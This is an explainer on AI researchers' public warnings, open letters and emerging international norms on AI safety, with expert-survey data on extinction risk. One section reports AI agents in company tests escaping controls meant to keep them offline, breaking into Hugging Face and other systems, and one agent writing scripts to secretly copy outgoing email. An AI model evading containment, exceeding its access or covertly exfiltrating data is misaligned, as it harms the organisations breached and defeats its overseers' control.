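# Researchers' public warnings about AI, and the international norms that followed

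## Background: the warnings, the incidents and what counts as a norm

Since 2023, well-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have warned the public and governments that the technology they helped build could cause a catastrophe. They have used open letters, resignations, testimony, briefings and essays. Over the same period, states and companies have made a growing number of written promises to develop AI safely. People disagree about how far the warnings led to the promises, and about whether either has changed what AI developers do.

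By the autumn of 2026 the warnings had reached heads of government. On 13 November Geoffrey Hinton, the British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, told EU leaders in Dublin that AI could destroy the world, according to LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*. Arab News' *EU leaders to hold first ever talks on AI in Dublin* noted that the leaders had never met to discuss AI before. They also invited Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, which had opposed calls for a slowdown. Six days later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Their governments had agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents with each other. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reported that Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" that same month.

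| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | Open letter on research priorities for AI (Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit) |
| July 2015 | Open letter on autonomous weapons |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles |
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles |
| March 2023 | "Pause Giant AI Experiments" letter |
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google; Statement on AI Extinction Risk |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration |
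| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul |
| June 2024 | "A Right to Warn" letter by AI company staff |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe AI convention opens for signature; UN Global Digital Compact |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face incident; tech employees' letter on a coordinated slowdown |
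| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from the AI company Anthropic; essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" by its chief executive, Dario Amodei; Finnish-Norwegian declaration on frontier AI; US-China agreement on an incident channel; White House accord with six companies |
| 13 October 2026 | Scientists' letter on an international oversight body |
| 13 November 2026 | Hinton briefs EU leaders |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

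The warnings cluster in the spring of 2023 and the late summer of 2026. The first cluster followed the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass public, and the second followed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. If public opinion changed after a warning, people may therefore have been reacting to the warning or to the product or incident that preceded it.

### Four terms

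Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a rule for "frontier AI" covers different systems each year unless its drafters fix a threshold.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes, but some definitions are stricter than others. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, an expert body that delivered its first report in September 2026, defines it as the point at which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The newspaper itself uses a looser definition, in which a system acts outside its rules and its operators find it difficult to stop it, steer it or undo what it did. The definition used greatly affects any count of incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think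 tank, found 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August 2026, which is only plausible under something like the looser definition.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* puts extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the harms researchers warn about are much less severe. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun, called the destruction of humanity "an extreme" and added that an AI system that shut down the banks would also be very serious. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has been among the most persistent in warning about AI, told AFP that his existential fears do not concern current systems. In an explainer that Gulf News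 carried, he rated human misuse as the higher risk for the next year or two.

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. By September 2026, the Trump administration was also using "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, following Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the two governments' announcements of the same talks, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the American term.

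The double meaning has already caused confusion. In November the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed contact suspected "SI" of causing a run of computer outages. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* told readers that the letters meant superintelligence. Investigators and the companies attributed the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. Anyone reading an American document or poll question from late 2026 needs to check which sense its drafters meant.

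### The July incident and later disclosures

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of several models working as agents, programs that take actions on their own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and acknowledged its part on 21 July. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the disclosures that followed. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations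 during tests, Meta reported one such case on 5 August, and Google confirmed three on 18 September. On 24 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health-statistics portal in June. OpenAI said on 25 September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, and on 26 September it announced a pause in training its most advanced models. On 28 September it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 18 November it disclosed that another agent had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email but never ran them.

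Russell counts the July events as a significant loss of control. LeCun sees them as engineering failures and no evidence of existential risk, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported, and other critics of the industry blame lax security. The facts are consistent with both readings. The agents did things nobody had asked them to do, and OpenAI could have caught them sooner. It missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The July events are a doubtful case under the strict definition of loss of control, because the published accounts describe a company that noticed late rather than one that tried and failed to stop its agents.

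Most of what the public knows comes from the companies. Google confirmed its three cases only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days in total on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked for a review of only the week from 7 to 13 July. Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, has found some attempts from the outside, including one on a Canadian government website, which it would not confidently attribute to OpenAI.

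### What counts as a norm

An international norm on AI is a shared expectation among states, or among companies across borders, about how AI should be developed, whether or not it is law. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and most scholars start from this definition. The word "appropriate" separates a norm from a habit. If every laboratory tests its models before release because testing is good business, testing is a habit, and it becomes a norm once a laboratory that skips the tests is expected to explain why to the others.

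Nobody can observe an expectation directly, but Finnemore and Sikkink noted that norms lead people to offer excuses and justifications, which can be observed. When US officials explained at length why they still needed landmines in Korea, they showed that they recognised an emerging norm against the weapon. There are faint signs of this in AI. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to tell his government about the health-portal breach, as though a developer owes a foreign government prompt notice. OpenAI offered the excuse that its models "took actions we did not intend". This exchange alone does not establish a norm, but many like it would be decent evidence of one.

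Norms can exist without documents, and governments can sign documents that create no norm. It helps to keep four things apart:

- A principle states a general aim. The Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up at a conference in California in 2017, include the aim that AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their working lives.
- A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company or state that carries no legal penalty if broken. In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised safety measures with no formal means of enforcement.
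- Soft law consists of written commitments, such as declarations and principles, that no court can enforce. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed on the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in 2023.
- A treaty binds in law the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is one.

The categories overlap, since states can turn principles into soft law by writing them into a declaration. Measuring compliance depends on whether a text names a party that must do a particular thing. Many declarations do not, so nobody can break them. The accord is an arrangement between one government and companies in its own country, so it would need counterparts elsewhere before it reflected an international norm.

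### How norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink described the life cycle of a norm in three stages. In the first, emergence, people or groups known as norm entrepreneurs try to persuade states to adopt a new norm, usually from the platform of an organisation. If they persuade enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink read the evidence as showing that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. In the second stage, the cascade, states join largely because they want to be seen as respectable members of international society and because states that have already joined press them to. In the third, internalisation, officials and professionals follow the norm from habit and hardly anyone argues about it. A norm does not necessarily pass from one stage to the next, and many never reach the tipping point.

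A norm's progress depends on which states join as well as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. For frontier AI, the critical states are the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, so a declaration signed by a hundred other states could still leave the norm in its first stage. Norm entrepreneurs are easy to find. Hinton acted as one in Dublin, where he argued strongly for global governance, according to the Irish premier, Micheál Martin. Others include the more than 100 experts who called for independent oversight of AI companies in a September letter, which *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported on. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway also acted as norm entrepreneurs that month, when they proposed that governments should require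 tests before release and bar models that fail them.

Scientists can also influence governments as experts, without campaigning for a rule. In his introduction to a 1992 issue of the journal *International Organization*, Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests for valid knowledge, and a practical aim. Officials turn to such a network when a problem is technical and they are unsure what to do.

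It is unclear whether AI researchers form an epistemic community, whose members should agree on what counts as knowledge. About 400 scientists from 34 countries signed the October letter on an international oversight body, which suggests a common aim, but LeCun did not sign. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls percentage estimates of doom "absolutely unscientific", which is a disagreement about what counts as knowledge.

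Events can prompt governments to act too. In *After Disaster* (1997), the American public policy scholar Thomas Birkland developed the idea of a focusing event, a sudden and relatively rare event that does harm or points to greater harm to come, and that policymakers and the public learn of at almost the same time. Such events put an issue on the agenda and strengthen groups that already wanted change, but governments may still do nothing. The July incident fits the definition fairly well, although the damage was modest and people mostly feared what a stronger system might do. Russell has suggested that governments may need a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" before they act.

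### From warning to conduct

The claim that researchers' warnings have changed how companies develop AI rests on a chain of five links.

1. From warning to coverage: journalists report the warning, and AI risk gets more attention than it would have had anyway.
2. From coverage to opinion: people who see the reports grow more worried, or the issue gains salience. Salience is how much an issue weighs with people against other issues, as distinct from how worried they say they are when asked about it. A voter may tell a pollster that AI frightens her and then vote on the price of food.
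3. From opinion to political action: legislators and ministers act because voters care, and would not have acted otherwise.
4. From political action to an international norm: governments carry a domestic concern abroad and come to expect something of one another.
5. From norm to changed conduct: developers do something that costs them money or time and that they would not have done without the norm.

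Each link needs its own evidence and has rival explanations. The July incident could have produced headlines, worry and diplomacy without any letter. The effects of the warnings are also hard to separate from those of the incident, because the people giving the warnings cite it. In his September essay, for example, Amodei argued that a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one in July, could have done catastrophic damage.

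A later link in the chain can hold even when an earlier one fails, because influence can skip links. The EU leaders in Dublin heard Hinton in person. If he changed their minds, he did so without first persuading voters, so flat opinion polls would not count against his influence. Companies can also respond to a warning directly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Amodei's essay by promising independent evaluators employee-like access, though no state had asked him to. The early links can also hold while later ones fail. Coxon's resignation post drew 153 million views in 36 hours, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, and more than 100 Democrats urged the Speaker of the US House of Representatives to cancel the recess so that members could draft AI safeguards. The Speaker instead sent members home to campaign for the midterm elections.

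## What the warnings say and what they ask for

Most of the warnings are written texts, though a few are announcements by one person. Some of the texts contain a demand with a deadline, and others contain no demand. Judging whether a warning succeeded requires knowing what its signatories wanted, which can be learned from reading the text. The text cannot show what the warning caused, even where a government later did what a letter's signatories had asked for.

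### From principles to a pause

The Future of Life Institute organised the earliest warnings. In its open letter of January 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and thousands of others asked for more research into making AI robust and beneficial. They wrote mainly for other researchers and mentioned harm only as pitfalls to avoid. The 23 Asilomar Principles of 2017 were closer to rules of conduct and included an appeal to developers not to cut corners on safety while racing one another. Leaders of AI laboratories agreed to them, according to the reference page *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* Neither document identified a system that anyone should stop building.

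The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The letter quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with great care, and said this was not happening. It also quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and replied that the point had come.

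The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, develop minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. The letter's footnotes cite both a critique of existing language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the proposed pause would not affect other AI research or products already on the market.

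Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the letter became news on 29 March, among them Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. Anyone could add a name, and the total later reached 31,810. The Future of Life Institute checks signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review them.

The laboratories built systems far more powerful than the original GPT-4 without pausing, and no government imposed a moratorium. OpenAI halted the training of its most advanced models in September 2026, but it acted alone and after its own agents had misbehaved. The letter's signatories had wanted all the leading developers to stop together, before anything went wrong.

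The letter therefore failed to achieve its main demand, as many signatories had expected. *Why They're Worried* (2023), by Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports what early signatories said about their motives. Relatively few had signed because they expected AI to destroy humanity. More were worried about the speed at which companies were competing, and many doubted that a six-month pause would happen or achieve much. The findings cannot be generalized to all 31,810 signatories, because the students heard only from early ones who were willing to answer. The answers are still good evidence that people signed without believing in the pause, so the number of signatures overstates support for it.

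### A resignation and a single sentence

Hinton had not signed. He told The New York Times in May 2023 that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he left his job there. He warned that false images and text would flood the internet, that AI would take jobs, and that later systems might become more intelligent than people. He made no formal demand and added that Google had acted very responsibly. Someone who resigns bears the consequences alone but does not have to negotiate wording with others, so Hinton could say exactly what he feared, as few signatories of a joint letter can.

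The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. It calls the danger of extinction from AI a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers cut the statement to 22 words so that as many people as possible could accept it, according to an article from The Verge that techyes reposted. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories at launch. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell signed, as did three company heads who had not signed the pause letter two months earlier: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed professors from Chinese universities and noted that no leaders from Meta had signed.

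The statement has no addressee, and nobody in particular is responsible for a "global priority". The organisers instead wanted to make experts' concern common knowledge, so that each expert would know that others were worried and that the others knew it too. They thought experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They explained this in a preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) observed was more than twice as long as the statement. For this purpose, the list of names matters more than the statement itself.

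### Company staff, red lines and a conditional ban

The next warning came from thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) listed risks from entrenched inequality and manipulation to loss of control and human extinction. Their demands concerned employees' freedom to speak about such risks. They argued that companies had little obligation to share what they knew about their systems, so staff were among the few people who could hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements silenced staff, and whistleblower laws mostly protected people who reported illegal acts, while no law yet covered many of these risks.

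They asked the companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no financial retaliation for it
- an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
- a culture in which staff can raise such concerns openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

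This list is the most practical in any of the early warnings, since a company could adopt it in a week without slowing any research. The signatories also conceded that once a proper anonymous channel existed, staff should try it before going public. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter but did not sign it.

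In September 2025 Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level UN meeting in New York. A red line here means a use or behaviour of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley that Russell founded. More than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations had supported the call by launch, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories included former presidents, economists, computer scientists and a few people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

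The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and the loss of human control, among other harms. Its signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but did not specify what the lines should be. In the questions and answers published with the call, the organisers offered examples, such as bans on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that replicate themselves without permission. They added that the campaign did not endorse any specific red line and that scientists and diplomats would have to define them. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* described the letter as suggesting possible routes to a treaty without demanding concrete next steps.

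On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which was shorter and harsher than its earlier text. Signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports doing so. More than 800 people had signed at its release, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the total has since passed 134,000. The preamble mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and possible extinction. Early signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry, a wider range of political allegiances than any of the earlier letters had.

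The statement does not specify who would impose the ban, how broad a consensus would have to be or how anyone would measure public support. Its supporters also described it in different ways. The announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quoted Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that experts want to ban superintelligence. It also quoted Russell, a signatory, as saying "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He took the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Both readings fit the text, because a ban that lapses once a technology is safe is close to a safety requirement if safety is achievable and close to a permanent ban if it isn't.

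### The demands of 2026

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face incident. Employees of the leading AI companies signed it, and the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier".

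akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list saved on launch day, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Amodei signed. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Anthropic's chief science officer. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

Jacob Coxon is on the launch-day list as an Anthropic employee. By September he had publicly resigned, as Hinton had three years before. The title of Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", marks a change from the text he had signed in July, according to which society "may need the option to buy time". Also in September, Hinton and Bengio published a paper on automated AI research with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Academics and company scientists had signed the same sentence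 in 2023, and now some of them were writing the argument together.

On 13 October about 400 scientists asked for an international body to oversee advanced AI. By then the demands included containment standards and a registry of incidents, both of which an official could start drafting.

| Date | Text and organiser | Signatories | Main harms named | Demand | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments (Future of Life Institute) | Over 1,100 at launch, 31,810 later; open to anyone | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement of people, loss of control | Stop training systems above GPT-4 for at least six months | AI laboratories, then governments |
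| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk (Center for AI Safety) | Over 300 at launch; scientists, company heads, public figures | Extinction | None beyond "global priority" | None |
| June 2024 | A Right to Warn (the employees themselves) | 13 current and former company staff | Inequality, manipulation, loss of control, extinction | Four protections for staff who raise concerns | AI companies |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines (three research and policy organisations) | Over 200 individuals and 70 organisations at launch | Pandemics, disinformation, unemployment, loss of control | Agreement on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | Governments |
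| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence (Future of Life Institute) | Over 800 at launch, over 134,000 later; open to anyone | Economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, extinction | Prohibition until two conditions hold | None |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier (company staff and two non-profits) | 1,134 on launch day, all at AI companies | AI progress outrunning human control | Develop tools for pacing AI development | US government |

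The demands moved from values to a pause, then to a ban with conditions, and finally to specific mechanisms, though these stages overlapped. In 2023 the pause letter had already asked for dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks, a system of audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research, all to be built alongside a pause. In 2026 the mechanisms became the main request, and "Pacing the Frontier" left open whether anyone would ever use them.

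The addressee also changed, and the signatories explained why. The pause letter was addressed first to the laboratories, on the assumption that they could stop if they chose to. By 2026, employees of those laboratories were writing that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down unless others do. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote "We can't do this unless everyone does" in his comment on the statement.

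Company staff replaced academics as the most conspicuous signatories. Company heads had already signed the one-sentence extinction statement in May 2023, but it contained no request for them to act. A more telling change is that a smaller share of employees hid their names, falling from nearly half of the Right to Warn signatories in 2024 to just under a quarter of the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories in 2026. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, signed both. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement, but its staff were well represented in 2026. Two of xAI's co-founders had signed in 2023, but Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) describes the company as the one conspicuous absence in 2026. Signing probably also became safer once a company's chief scientist had signed, so the larger number of names does not prove that more employees were worried.

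### What vague wording gains and costs

The pause letter and "Pacing the Frontier" both concern how fast the leading companies should go, but they differ on almost every detail needed to check whether their requests were met. The 2023 pause letter named GPT-4 as its threshold and called on every laboratory to pause immediately for at least six months, with governments to step in if the laboratories did not. "Pacing the Frontier", from 2026, asks one government to support an effort by unspecified others to develop tools that society "may need" at some unstated time. It refers to "the frontier of automated AI development", which is not a fixed threshold.

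By the autumn of 2023, anyone could see that the laboratories had ignored the pause letter. "Pacing the Frontier" sets no deadline for the US government, which could claim to have met the request by paying for a modest research programme.

"Pacing the Frontier" is worded more vaguely than the pause letter, but it attracted people who had not signed the earlier text, most notably Amodei. The pause letter has about 26 times as many signatures as "Pacing the Frontier" had a day after launch, but the comparison means little, since anyone could sign the pause letter and only employees of AI companies could sign the newer text. The Superintelligence Statement has far more signatures than either and makes the most drastic demand. Vague wording seems to attract signatories who would have to live with the consequences of clear demands, and to make much less difference to the general public.

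Timing complicates the comparison. Some of the staff who signed in July 2026 might have accepted a firmer text by then, because OpenAI's agents had just broken into other companies. Even Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

A dispute over the drafting is better evidence of the trade-off between precise wording and broad support. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, went through "Pacing the Frontier" clause by clause. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean today's security failures to one reader and the end of humanity to another. He would also have replaced the option to buy time with an option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Zvi Mowshowitz, who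 writes a newsletter on AI, published the critique and agreed that Soares' version stated the problem better, but he supported the drafters because he believed the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. He also thought the ambiguity about risks was deliberate and right. This is the judgement of one well-informed observer, who offered no test of it, but the comments that signatories left on the site support it.

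Seventy of the 1,134 launch-day signatories left a comment. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wanted the infrastructure in place in case the world soon needed a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the laboratories would start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. Luke Drago, also of Thinking Machines, feared that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power in a few hands. People who comment may hold stronger or more unusual views than those who don't,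 so the comments don't show how common each view was among the signatories. They do show that people who signed the same sentence would disagree as soon as a government proposed an actual slowdown. Struckman and Kupiec had found similar disagreement among signatories of the far more specific pause letter, so precise wording does not guarantee agreement either.

When a statement is vague, journalists also have to fill in what it leaves out. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately described the statement as a request for help building tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. But 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which carried a CNN report, said the staff had urged the US government to slow the pace of development, which the statement Hadfield and Sawyer signed did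 not do.

Organisers often put what they left out of a statement into a second document that the signatories did not sign. The Future of Life Institute followed the pause letter with policy recommendations and answers to common questions, and warned that the answers did not necessarily reflect signatories' views. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, used the press release for the extinction statement to call for global action on the scale of the effort to prevent nuclear war, a demand that the 22-word statement does not include. The red lines campaigners put their examples of red lines in their questions and answers, with a similar disclaimer. Politicians should therefore judge what signatories support by the statement they signed, which usually covers much less than the organisers want.

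## Whether the warners speak for their field

Like most AI researchers, Hinton, Bengio and the other famous signatories think the field should take catastrophic risks seriously. But researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, when dangerous systems might arrive and what to do about them. Much of the evidence comes from surveys that at least 85% of the invited researchers did not answer, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the broad pattern.

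### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads in Berkeley, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 wave, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers. One question concerned the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a wording that covers existential risk in general, not only extinction. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

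A median of 5% and a mean of 16% can describe the same sample because a few people gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 80%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%. The mean is 16%, but it would also be 5% without the two highest answers. A journalist could truthfully report that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5%, that researchers put it at 16% on average, or that four in ten put it at 10% or more. In the real survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

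The wording of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares four versions of the extinction question. Most produced a median of 5%, but the one that named people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause produced a median of 10%. Extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by all routes combined. Different respondents answered each version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but naming a cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

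Wording affects forecasts of timing even more. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was whether all occupations could be fully automated, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats such effects as a known weakness of expert surveys and also warns about selection bias.

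Many AI researchers are both hopeful and worried. Grace and colleagues found that about 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. A researcher can therefore sign the extinction statement and keep building AI without being a hypocrite, if she thinks the likely benefits outweigh a risk that she wants others to help reduce.

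Only about 15% of the invited researchers took part in 2023. In a comment under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called lilly objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because people who think AI is very dangerous may avoid a career in it. The organisers found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but they could not compare the opinions of those who answered with those who didn't. If everyone who didn't answer put the risk below 10%, only about 6 to 8% of the invited researchers would put it at 10% or more, which is unlikely but can't be ruled out from the survey.

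A Harvard book talk in March 2026 shows how strong selection can be. Before Soares presented his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the median estimate among 89 attendees was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure on a very similar question. Kestin and Soares attribute much of the gap to who chose to come, though their question also asked people to assume that nobody would seriously impede AI companies.

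AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Among 1,489 answers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or lasting, severe disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18%, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. About a tenth of the researchers contacted replied. They answered nineteen months before the Hugging Face incident, so their worry cannot be a reaction to the events or warnings of 2026.

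The median had doubled since 2023, but a small change in the answers could have caused that. If two of the three people who answered 5% in the ten-person example had answered 10% instead, the median would have doubled to 10%, while the mean would have risen only from 16% to 17%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump when a few of them move up to the next round number. The lower response rate might also explain some of the increase.

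### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements. Just over three quarters agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Some respondents must have agreed with both, which is consistent if they think the risks deserve attention but less than they get.

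Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They think future systems will have no goals of their own and that users can switch off any that misbehave. People in the second expect advanced systems to act as agents and develop drives to preserve themselves. The second view extended beyond safety specialists, since 51% of the whole sample expected such drives to emerge, while 35% thought people could always turn a misbehaving system off.

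The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that safety researchers should start by explaining their concepts better. But the concern may come first, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning.

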